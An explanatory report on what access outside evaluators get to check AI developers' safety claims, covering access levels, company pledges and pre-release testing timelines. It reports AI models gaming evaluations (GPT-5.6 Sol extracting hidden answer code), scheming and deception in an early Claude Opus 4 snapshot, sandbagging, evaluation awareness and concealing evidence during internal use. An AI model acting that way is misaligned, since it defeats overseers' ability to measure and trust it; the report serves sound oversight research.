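# Access for outside checks of AI developers' safety claims: what is offered, what is delivered and what outsiders can get for themselves

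## What does an outsider need to see to check a safety claim?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models publish safety claims about a model's dangerous abilities, its protection against misuse, its behaviour, or the company's own safety practices. An external evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests these models or examines those practices. Much of the evidence for a safety claim is inside the company, so an outside check depends on access: which version of the model the evaluator can use, what the developer discloses about it, and how much time the evaluator has. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true, and "evaluation" to mean any work that measures or describes a system or the company behind it. According to the paper, most outside assessments still rely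 on public information and public products, which rarely provide enough detail for meaningful assurance.

A typical claim is that a model gives no serious help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. In July 2025, OpenAI published a hedged form of this claim for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that browses the web and runs code. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give meaningful help, but it still treated the launch as "High capability" in biology and chemistry and activated the matching safeguards. Developers put such claims in a system card, the document they publish with a model to report their tests and safeguards.

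Suppose a biologist with no ties to the developer wants to test the claim. She can type questions into the public chatbot, or send them from her own program through the API (application programming interface), which lets outside software send text to a model on the company's servers and get text back. She asks for help with a step towards making a dangerous virus, and the model refuses. This is hardly evidence for the claim, because the model might refuse whether or not it has the knowledge to help.

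Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and also run classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. A determined user may get past both safeguards. To find out whether a model can't do something harmful or only refuses to, an evaluator therefore needs the classifiers switched off and access to a helpful-only model, a version that follows instructions but has not learned to refuse harmful ones.

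SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, examined two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's limited release on 26 June 2026: the launch candidate, which had been trained to refuse harmful requests, and a "helpful-only" version without those refusals. One task in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* asks a model to design genetic sequences that get past the screening software of companies that sell synthetic DNA. The launch candidate refused outright. The helpful-only version set a new high score. On the large majority of attempts, it found a known method that evades one commercial screening algorithm, though SecureBio judged the method inconvenient for an attacker in practice. An evaluator with only the launch candidate would have learned nothing about the model's ability at this task.

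An outsider also needs to know which checkpoint the evaluator tested. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training, and the developer may release a later one. In April 2026, SecureBio measured 53.2% for a pre-release checkpoint of GPT-5.5 on World Class Bio, a set of 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold. SecureBio's later report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives that model a score of 68% and places GPT-5.5 about nine percentage points lower, or roughly 59%. The six-point gap between the two GPT-5.5 scores could come from a different checkpoint or different software around the model, and readers can't tell which from the name "GPT-5.5" alone.

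Even a full set of scores doesn't settle what counts as "serious". Epoch AI, a research institute, found that models have quickly approached perfect marks on most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk. On SecureBio's harder virology test, the GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored only 52%, but that beat every human expert who had taken it. These results show what a model knows. According to Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, SecureBio aims to move on to testing whether a model expands what people can do, which takes an experiment with people. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran one, which the Future of Life Institute summarises in *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, the other also had Claude with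 its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trial at the six other companies it compared. Our biologist could recruit participants and hire graders without asking anyone, but she could not get that version of Claude. The trial covers only part of the claim, because a plan on paper is still some way from work in a laboratory.

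She would also want the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, which companies often hide from ordinary users or summarise for them. When a model fails a question, this text may reveal whether it lacked the knowledge or underperformed on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. The deepest level of access is to the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Whoever holds them can run the model without the company's filters, retrain it and inspect its internal workings.

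### Offered, delivered and independently obtained access

Offered access is what a developer says, in a policy, pledge or contract, that evaluators may see and use. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), for example, OpenAI invites outside experts to confirm, or add evidence to, its claims about critical capabilities and mitigations. For the biology claim, such an invitation becomes informative once it specifies a version of the model, the state of the filters and a number of days. A contract can also grant less than the developer first offered. In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, access like an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements that OpenAI signed that November but found that they did not meet the pledge.

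Delivered access is the access evaluators actually received. SecureBio had two GPT-5.5 checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's content filters off but the models' trained refusals intact. On a series of protein-design tasks, the checkpoint refused so often that SecureBio found it difficult to conclude anything from the remaining runs. SecureBio also said that it had not systematically tested whether a motivated user could break the refusals. Developers also report what access they gave. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI stated that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. The evaluator's account is usually better evidence, provided it includes the details of the access. SecureBio has committed to publishing the configurations and access window for each assessment, and to stating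 when it considers its access insufficient.

Outsiders can get access independently by using a public service or downloading weights that a company has released. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* introduces a tracker of refusals on biology questions, which the organisation updates as new models come out. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, researchers reported getting accurate instructions in conversations with three 2024 models, including Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published. The paper is partly an argument against the idea that hands-on laboratory skill, which text cannot convey, still protects against misuse, and a reader who holds that idea will not accept accurate text as proof of serious help. But a clear strength of the method is that an outsider needs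 nobody's permission to show that a model answers questions its developer said it would refuse. When the model does refuse, the outsider faces the biologist's puzzle again, unless the weights are available.

### Model access, information and time

"Access" has meant several things in these examples. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time.

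Access to the model ranges from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. Charnock and colleagues also count access to checkpoints, helpful-only versions, the raw chain of thought and a switch for the classifiers as black-box, because none of these exposes the model's internals. The main weakness of black-box testing is that sampling can miss rare answers. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator who draws 100 answers will miss it about 90% of the time (0.999 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.90), and would need about 3,000 to cut the chance of a miss to 5%. The result also depends on elicitation, the evaluator's skill in getting the model to show the most it can do.

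Grey-box access adds some internal signals and controls. Among these are log-probabilities, which record how likely the model considered each token, or piece of text, that it might have written next. With them an evaluator can calculate the chance of a particular answer without waiting for it to turn up:

P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × P(t₃ | question, t₁, t₂) × …

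where t₁, t₂ and so on are the successive tokens of the answer. The formula covers one wording at a time, and a dangerous answer has many wordings, so it reduces the need for sampling but does not abolish it. Grey-box access also includes fine-tuning, which is further training on examples that the evaluator picks. If a few hundred examples bring out an ability that no prompt could, the ability was there, and the earlier failure was a failure of elicitation.

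White-box access gives an evaluator full access to a model's internals. The evaluator can read and alter activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, and can use gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would shift the output. Charnock and colleagues cite work on models with open weights in which such methods exposed harmful behaviour that questioning alone had missed. As of January 2026, when they wrote, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. That may be changing. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, researchers from the company Goodfire will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs, though mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers.

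The second dimension, information, covers training data, the configuration in which the model will run, the developer's internal tests, and the safeguards. An evaluator who knows the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) can tell whether a refusal comes from those instructions. An evaluator with the company's full test reports can check whether a low score reflects a real limit or a half-hearted attempt. As for time, Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators with three weeks or less to find mostly obvious problems, because they must use the tests they already have and cannot fix and rerun the ones that fail. With longer access, however, the developer may keep changing the model, and the evaluator may end up with results for a version that nobody releases.

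More access on one dimension seldom makes up for a lack of it on another. An evaluator who can only ask the model questions will not find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour), even with complete documents on the training data. Thousands of pages are of little use to an evaluator who has five days to read them.

Charnock and colleagues combine the dimensions into three Access Levels, which they match to the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. At Access Level 1 (AL1), the evaluator gets everything on the black-box list, an outline of the topics in the training data, the system prompt, the developer's claims about its own tests, a description of the filters with their performance figures, and at least 20 business days. The evaluator can then run prepared tests, compare results with the filters on and off,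 and read the model's reasoning. The paper recommends AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models.

At AL2 the evaluator can also fine-tune the model without restrictions, control how it samples its answers, see log-probabilities and the classifiers' responses to each prompt, and read a detailed description of the company's test methods. This lets them train the model to stop refusing, estimate how often rare outputs occur, and learn which attacks the filters only just caught. The paper describes AL2 as within reach for developers today. AL3 adds activations, gradients, direct access to the classifiers, full internal reports with transcripts, and more than 20 business days. The evaluator can then search the model's internals for signs of sandbagging and compare the company's reported results with the records behind them.

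AL1 is a demanding standard, despite its modest label. SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 fell short of it because SecureBio had about a week instead of four, and the model's refusals had not been removed. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the same three levels but moves the raw chain of thought and the system prompt up to AL2. The itemised list of access is therefore more informative than the label, since an evaluation described as "at AL1" may or may not have included reading the model's reasoning.

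### Which access for which claim

The biology claim is about ability, but developers also make other kinds of claims. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In its safety overview, OpenAI called Astra "better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol", which is a claim about the model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also lists company safety protocols among the things to evaluate. The minimums below are inferred from Charnock and colleagues' lists, except those for company practice, which follow Brundage and colleagues.

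| Kind of claim | Example | Least access that could test it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | The model gives no serious help in making a biological weapon | AL1, with a helpful-only version of the launch candidate, filters off | Abilities that prompting fails to bring out; fine-tuning at AL2 gives a firmer upper limit |
| Strength of safeguards | Refusals and filters keep the risk of severe harm low | Public access to refute it; AL1 to support it, and AL2 where the claim covers skilled attackers | Attacks that nobody has tried |
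| The model's dispositions | The new model is better aligned than the last | AL1 with raw chain of thought and several checkpoints for open misbehaviour; AL3 for concealed misbehaviour | Conduct outside the tests, above all in the company's internal use |
| Company practice | The company follows its own safety rules | Internal records and staff interviews; no level of model access is enough | Whatever the company leaves out of the records |

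Safeguards are the one case in which an outsider can make much progress in checking a claim with only the public product. After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release, SecureBio found that it refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. A result like that counts against a strong claim whatever the company's internal figures are. Evidence that supports a claim is harder to get, because a hundred failed attacks may mean either that the filter is good or that the attacker was unskilled. An evaluator needs to know how the filter works to tell which.

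Dispositions fit the Access Levels least well because Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for tests of dangerous capability. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would (evaluation awareness), so the most telling evidence comes from training and from ordinary work inside the company. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research sets out to learn whether OpenAI's training rewards models for subverting controls, and whether models do so in internal use. Querying a model through an API cannot settle either question. METR, another evaluator, goes further in a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), saying that experiments on unreleased models should ideally come with the codebase and infrastructure access of an employee who studies similar questions.

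Access to the model is of little help in checking claims about a company's practices. Harm can come from a system that a company uses only internally, or from a decision to release too early, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see governance records, training processes and the allocation of computing power, and to interview staff. They grade the confidence that such an audit provides on a separate scale of AI Assurance Levels.

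A small group of organisations does most of the testing that developers and governments cite. METR measures how well models can carry out substantial general-purpose tasks, and has recently begun assessing alignment and monitoring at OpenAI. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. SecureBio tests models' knowledge and skills relevant to biological misuse, and the safeguards against it. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, assessed 30 models across several security-critical domains between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute. Agreements in 2024 gave it access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before and after release (SC Media, *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access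 to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*). In 2025 the US government turned CAISI towards national security, and its remit now includes looking for backdoors and other covert behaviour in rival states' AI systems.

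## What access do developers say they offer?

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed with several governments that public bodies should help test advanced models before and after release. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

The words "if at all" let each company set its own terms. OpenAI has described its terms at some length in blog posts and excerpts from its contracts.

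### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

OpenAI divides outside testing into three forms. In an independent evaluation, an organisation such as METR or SecureBio runs its own tests, often on an early checkpoint. In a methodology review, outsiders examine how OpenAI ran and interpreted its own tests. In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their field and answer a survey about it.

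Expert probing contributed to the biology claim about ChatGPT agent. OpenAI gave a panel of experts a helpful-only model and asked them to invent their own biological scenarios, from beginning to end. The experts then scored how much the model could help someone like themselves and how much it could help a novice. This is useful evidence about the quality of the model's advice, but weaker evidence about how much it would help novices, since none took part.

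OpenAI used a methodology review for gpt-oss, its models with downloadable weights. The company tried to fine-tune the models into something dangerous in biology or cybersecurity, to see whether an attacker could. Over several weeks, it showed outside reviewers its approach and records of the test runs. It changed the procedure on some of their recommendations and published its reasons for declining the others. OpenAI argued that few organisations outside the large laboratories have the equipment to repeat such work. That is plausible, but reviewers who don't run their own experiments cannot discover a result that the company's experiments failed to produce. They can only judge whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion and propose further experiments.

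By default, OpenAI provides models that are meant for the public or ready for production, and it gives more access "when the evaluations necessitate it". For GPT-5, testers in biology and cybersecurity received versions with and without safeguards, and several other organisations could read the chain of thought directly. This includes most of the model access that Charnock and colleagues classify as AL1. However, OpenAI decides what is necessary, and its account includes no criteria for that decision, no minimum number of days and no way to appeal a refusal. It also includes no way to apply, so evaluators have to wait for an invitation.

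An evaluator who accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidentiality and check facts. The contract excerpts define confidential information broadly, to include unreleased models, their saved versions and whatever an evaluator learns from using them. This covers helpful-only versions, which OpenAI does not release to the public, so an evaluator's most informative results about a dangerous capability are likely to stay confidential unless OpenAI approves their publication. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results.

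On 22 September 2026 OpenAI published priorities and principles for outside assessments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports two definitions the document relies on. A safety claim is a specific assertion that evidence can test, and it should include the conditions it covers and its limits. A safety case combines such claims into one argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. A claim written to that standard is more useful to an outsider than a sentence like "the safeguards are strong", because she can see which conditions to test.

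The document names four areas for assessment:

- **Safety cases.** Assessors would ask whether the evidence holds up, whether staff kept to the stated conditions, and whether training rewards deception.
- **Safeguards.** Assessors would try to break them with what OpenAI calls grey-box access.
- **Dangerous capabilities.** These include chemical, biological and cyber risks, and a model's ability to improve AI systems.
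- **Serious incidents of misalignment.** Assessors would investigate cases in which a model acted against its developer's intentions.

The first and last areas go beyond the 2025 account, which was mostly about testing finished or nearly finished models. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, assessments may run in parallel and last for weeks or months. The principles include agreed questions, transparent methods, competent and independent assessors, and proportionate access within limits set by law, security and intellectual property. A company could invoke intellectual property to withhold nearly everything that distinguishes AL3, from the model's activations to full internal reports. OpenAI may also mean something narrower by "grey-box" than Charnock and colleagues do. The principles also give the developer time to fix problems before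 publication and allow it to request redactions.

OpenAI expects disclosure from evaluators as well. In May 2026 it published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, a set of recommendations for designing valid tests. In a later post, *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says an assessment should disclose the system tested, the tools and software around it, the elicitation methods, the resources available, and the checks on the results. These details would have explained the two different scores for GPT-5.5 on World Class Bio. But an evaluator can report the version and configuration only if the developer has identified them.

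Developers offer almost all of this access voluntarily. The main exception may be OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for models that fall under California's frontier AI law or the European Union's AI Act. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, for the risk that a model evades oversight, some models that it uses only internally.

### What the rest of the industry says

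Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have safety frameworks that describe how they will assess and limit severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Meta later joined, says that under such frameworks internal teams typically assess a model in two stages. They first test whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. If it has, they test whether the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Outside assessors may support either stage "where appropriate", but the Forum believes their work should complement the internal process, not replace it.

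The Forum gives outside assessment three purposes. The first is confirmation, or checking the developer's own work. An assessor might rerun a test, examine whether a biology quiz measures the ability to build a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology, or check the whole argument from test results to a conclusion, such as the Forum's example that a model "cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". The second is robustness, in which assessors apply methods the developer did not choose, including attacks on the safeguards. The third is supplementation, in which outsiders provide skills or staff the developer lacks. The Forum acknowledges that supplementation is less about evaluating claims, so a company that reports working with outside experts may not have had any claim checked.

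Each purpose needs different access. To rerun a test, an assessor needs a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which the Forum says are often hard to obtain. For a robustness test, the Forum says a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough, and a version with limited safety training may help. SecureBio's DNA-screening results support a stronger position, since only the helpful-only version showed what the model could do.

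The Forum also wants assessors to receive only the "minimum information necessary", and it names training data and weights as property to protect. The argument for this is that every extra copy of a model or a dangerous test result could leak. But nobody knows the minimum in advance, because an assessor looking for a flaw in the company's reasoning can't say which document will reveal it, and the company may not know the flaw exists. The Forum accepts that sufficiently independent internal staff could carry out open-ended assessments. Such staff may be excellent testers, but readers outside the company would still be relying on the company's word.

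The Forum's report describes approaches that the Forum's members have used or considered. The report does not set a standard, and an evaluator could not use it to insist on access from Google or Meta.

### Red-teaming and research programmes

Developers also give larger numbers of outsiders access through red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave or get past its safeguards. More than 100 outside testers worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024, according to the company's entry in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They received snapshots of the model from different stages of training over several months, which was earlier and longer access than many specialist evaluators get. But OpenAI uses red teaming to stress-test particular safeguards and gather data for new tests, so participants contribute findings to the company and don't necessarily judge any safety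 claim.

A bug bounty is open to more people. The company pays people who report flaws, usually if they follow the programme's rules and give the company time to fix the flaws. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described its bounty as a way to protect training environments and secret algorithms. Someone who finds a way into a company server could claim a reward under that description, but it is less clear whether someone who shows that a model explains how to make a pathogen could. OpenAI also said that it had funded outside security researchers through a grant programme for cyber defence, which has a different aim.

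API credits are the simplest form of support, and OpenAI counts them among the ways it compensates assessors. They would pay for the biologist's repeated sampling, but only from the public model with its safeguards on. A week with a helpful-only model would help her more in checking a claim about capability than unlimited credits for the public one.

Government bodies have a separate route. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with both institutes, under which CAISI had early access to ChatGPT agent and later tested the released product by attacking it. The work with the two institutes included joint tests of the safeguards against biological misuse.

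### The offers of September 2026

None of these arrangements lets an outsider watch a company at work. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed to change that in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators whatever its competitors did. Altman made a matching pledge for OpenAI the same day. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes Anthropic's offer as access comparable to an employee's. Evaluators could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. As described, the offer goes beyond AL3 in one important respect, because it would let evaluators check claims about company practice.

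An employee's access is a vague measure, however, because large companies give a researcher on the training team very different permissions from someone in sales. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and the institute founded by Miles Brundage, tried to make the promise more exact in an open letter. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the Forum asked for the same systems, data, tools and spaces as a company's internal assessor has. This is a better measure because it ties access to the task. The Forum also asked for access to the board, freedom to publish, protection from retaliation, and several evaluators with different specialities at each company. The letter's signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

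Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The letter argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture is a poor choice. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. The company acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding are not yet settled.

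In November 2026, OpenAI turned its pledge into four contracts, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In a passage quoted by ITPro, the announcement offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, checkpoints and training data. The word "some" makes this offer narrower than the September wording. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than the pledge.

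President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, between the pledge and the contracts. NDTV Profit, in *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026), names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The signatories commit to internal controls and independent external auditors, but the clause on auditors sets no method for their reviews. An auditor could satisfy it by reading a company's policies or by spending months with its unreleased models. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Even so, OpenAI cited it as a reason for the November contracts.

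The table compares these offers. Its last column covers only the Accord, but Google, Meta and xAI may grant an individual evaluator more by contract. OpenAI and Anthropic have made the same commitment on auditors.

| | OpenAI: commissioned testing | OpenAI: embedded pilots | Anthropic: embedded evaluators | Google, Meta and xAI: the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Assessors and experts whom OpenAI invites | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, Goodfire | Accenture first; nonprofits under discussion | External auditors; qualifications not stated |
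| Model version | Public or production-ready by default; early checkpoints for some | Selected released and unreleased models, varying by assessor | Not stated | Not stated |
| Safeguards on or off | Off where OpenAI finds it necessary | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Information | Selected test results; chain of thought for some | Some code, training data, monitoring records and staff interviews | Training, staff, and how models are built and deployed; standards unsettled | Not stated |
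| Time | Not stated | Apollo Research four months; Transluce six weeks; others not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Right to publish | With OpenAI's written approval | Public reports; Apollo Research must consider OpenAI's requests for redaction | Standards unsettled | Not stated |
| Binding or not | Only through each contract | Only through each contract | Voluntary pledge; contract terms not stated | Voluntary |

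## What access did evaluators receive before release?

Companies rarely have to disclose how long an outside evaluator had a model before its release, so the public record is incomplete. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the access times that developers and evaluators chose to publish between March 2023 and April 2026. The author compiled the list with an AI model and checked only some entries, so its dates are less certain than those in evaluators' own reports. Even so, hardly any of the listed access periods clearly reach the 20 business days that the European Union's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations.

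### The first tests, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the launch. They included the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) evaluation team, which became METR in December 2023. OpenAI gave ARC several early versions of the model as part of its red teaming. ARC could not fine-tune them, and it did not get the released version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better.

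OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that ARC would have to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the risky capabilities of the released model. METR later stressed that the work was an informal pilot and not an audit. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and had no formal assurance that its findings would affect the release.

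The promises made at Bletchley in November 2023 changed little at first. A 2024 review of public information found only one recent case of a company giving a specialist evaluator a model before release. Google DeepMind had shared a model with UK AISI, and the reviewer considered that access minimal. METR seemed to have had no special access since its work on GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023.

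Google also gave outside groups a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" and let them turn its safety filters down or off. Some groups worked on it only one to three days a week, so they tested it on fewer days than they had access.

Access became more common later in 2024. UK AISI and its American counterpart published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December, according to AISI's list of its posts. But access could be brief. miclchen reports that METR had access to o1-mini for 12 days and o1-preview for six before testing ended on 9 September 2024.

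### Days or weeks: the tests of 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups days to test new models, down from months. Published testing periods partly support this. METR had an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for seven days that February. For o3 and o4-mini, which came out in April, OpenAI's system card gives 15 days and METR's report gives three weeks. The two figures would agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

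METR tested GPT-5 for longer, under OpenAI's policy of giving deeper access where necessary. METR received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. The 17 working days from first checkpoint to preliminary results are still slightly fewer than the European standard. According to miclchen, this is apparently the longest documented window among recent models. It is unclear whether METR could still use the model in the last week before release.

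METR could also read GPT-5's reasoning traces, and OpenAI answered questions about how it had trained the model. METR used the same approach that November for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, and published a summary of OpenAI's answers. Among other things, OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and had shared any techniques known to improve performance drastically.

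METR tried to rule out that it had badly underestimated the model, and many of its checks depended on these assurances from OpenAI. METR assumed they were true and had not verified them, so its finding of low risk is useful but is not an independent check of OpenAI's account. METR also did not assess the risk that a model sabotages work inside the company, partly because a convincing assessment might require much deeper cooperation from the developer.

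Google was less open about Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it had promised at Seoul to explain any part outsiders played in its assessments. It released an experimental version to the public on 25 March 2025 and published the model card, a short counterpart to a system card, about three weeks later. Time magazine reported that UK AISI received the model only after the March release.

Google later told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had used a version called Preview 05-06 for three to five weeks before deployment, with the filters off. The name dates that version to 6 May, when the public had already been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for weeks, so whether the testers had access "before release" depends on which release Google means. Google did not name the testers, and its own staff rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports, so readers can't learn what the testers thought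 they could not conclude.

In spring 2025, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version. Anthropic said the snapshot had a bug, which it fixed before release. Testing early gave Anthropic time to change the model, but Apollo's result could not show whether the fix had worked, so readers had to rely on Anthropic for that.

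Evaluators received later Claude models shortly before launch. UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before release, which Anthropic described as "fairly short notice". UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

Opus 4.6 is also the clearest case of an evaluator running out of time. According to miclchen, Apollo received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. That was probably right, since a hurried finding of "no evidence of scheming" would have reassured readers without good reason.

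An early version can also help an evaluator prepare for testing after the launch, as it did for CAISI with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in the released product, which at first looked useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. This is good evidence that outside testing helps, but CAISI developed the attack after the public already had the product.

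### The companies' own answers

The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 indicator compiles what eight companies said or published about external testing of their leading models. For several of them, it lists the deepest technical access that any outside evaluator received and the longest continuous period of access before deployment. The table uses "base model" to mean a model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

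| Company and model | Deepest access | Longest access | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | More than two weeks, at most three | Nine named organisations |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pre-release snapshots | Not stated | UK AISI and Apollo Research |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Black-box, filters off | More than three weeks, at most five | Not named |
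| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | More than five weeks | Not named |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Not stated | A Chinese state academy |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

xAI reported the best access of all, an unrestricted model for more than five weeks, but it did not name its evaluators, so outsiders cannot ask them to confirm this. OpenAI reported less access, but its answer is easier to check and roughly matches METR's account of the GPT-5 test. Developers were also asked for the longest period of access, which may have applied to one favoured evaluator while the others had a few days.

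No company in the indicator reported letting evaluators fine-tune a model or inspect its internals. The European Code includes activations and gradients in its examples of adequate access, so even the deepest access in the table falls well short of those examples. These companies offered model access at the level Charnock and colleagues call AL1. The two companies that gave evaluators the most time did not say who the evaluators were.

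The developers' answers also differ on when testing before release finished. OpenAI said that external testing of GPT-5 finished after the model was in broad use inside the company, while xAI and Z.ai said that theirs finished before broad internal use. If a model could sabotage its developer's work or speed up dangerous research, the risk begins with internal use, so a test that ends just before the public launch comes too late to prevent it.

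### The tests of 2026

METR had unusually good access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, and a guide to setting up the software that runs the model as a coding agent. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR did not state how many days it had.

Yet METR could not get a reliable measurement. It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats such attempts:

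| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not regard any of these numbers as robust. On the central question, it still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but it relied partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend. More time might have solved this problem, because METR could have repaired the tasks that the model was exploiting and run them again, but better access to the model would not have. AISI found cheating in all of its own cyber evaluations, so cheating is not limited to METR's tasks.

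OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved during internal use, some of which involved attempts to conceal evidence. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught the incidents and shared them. But METR noted that if later models show fewer incidents, they may have become either better behaved or better at avoiding detection. This type of test can't establish which, and METR wrote that finding out "requires deep access to internal systems".

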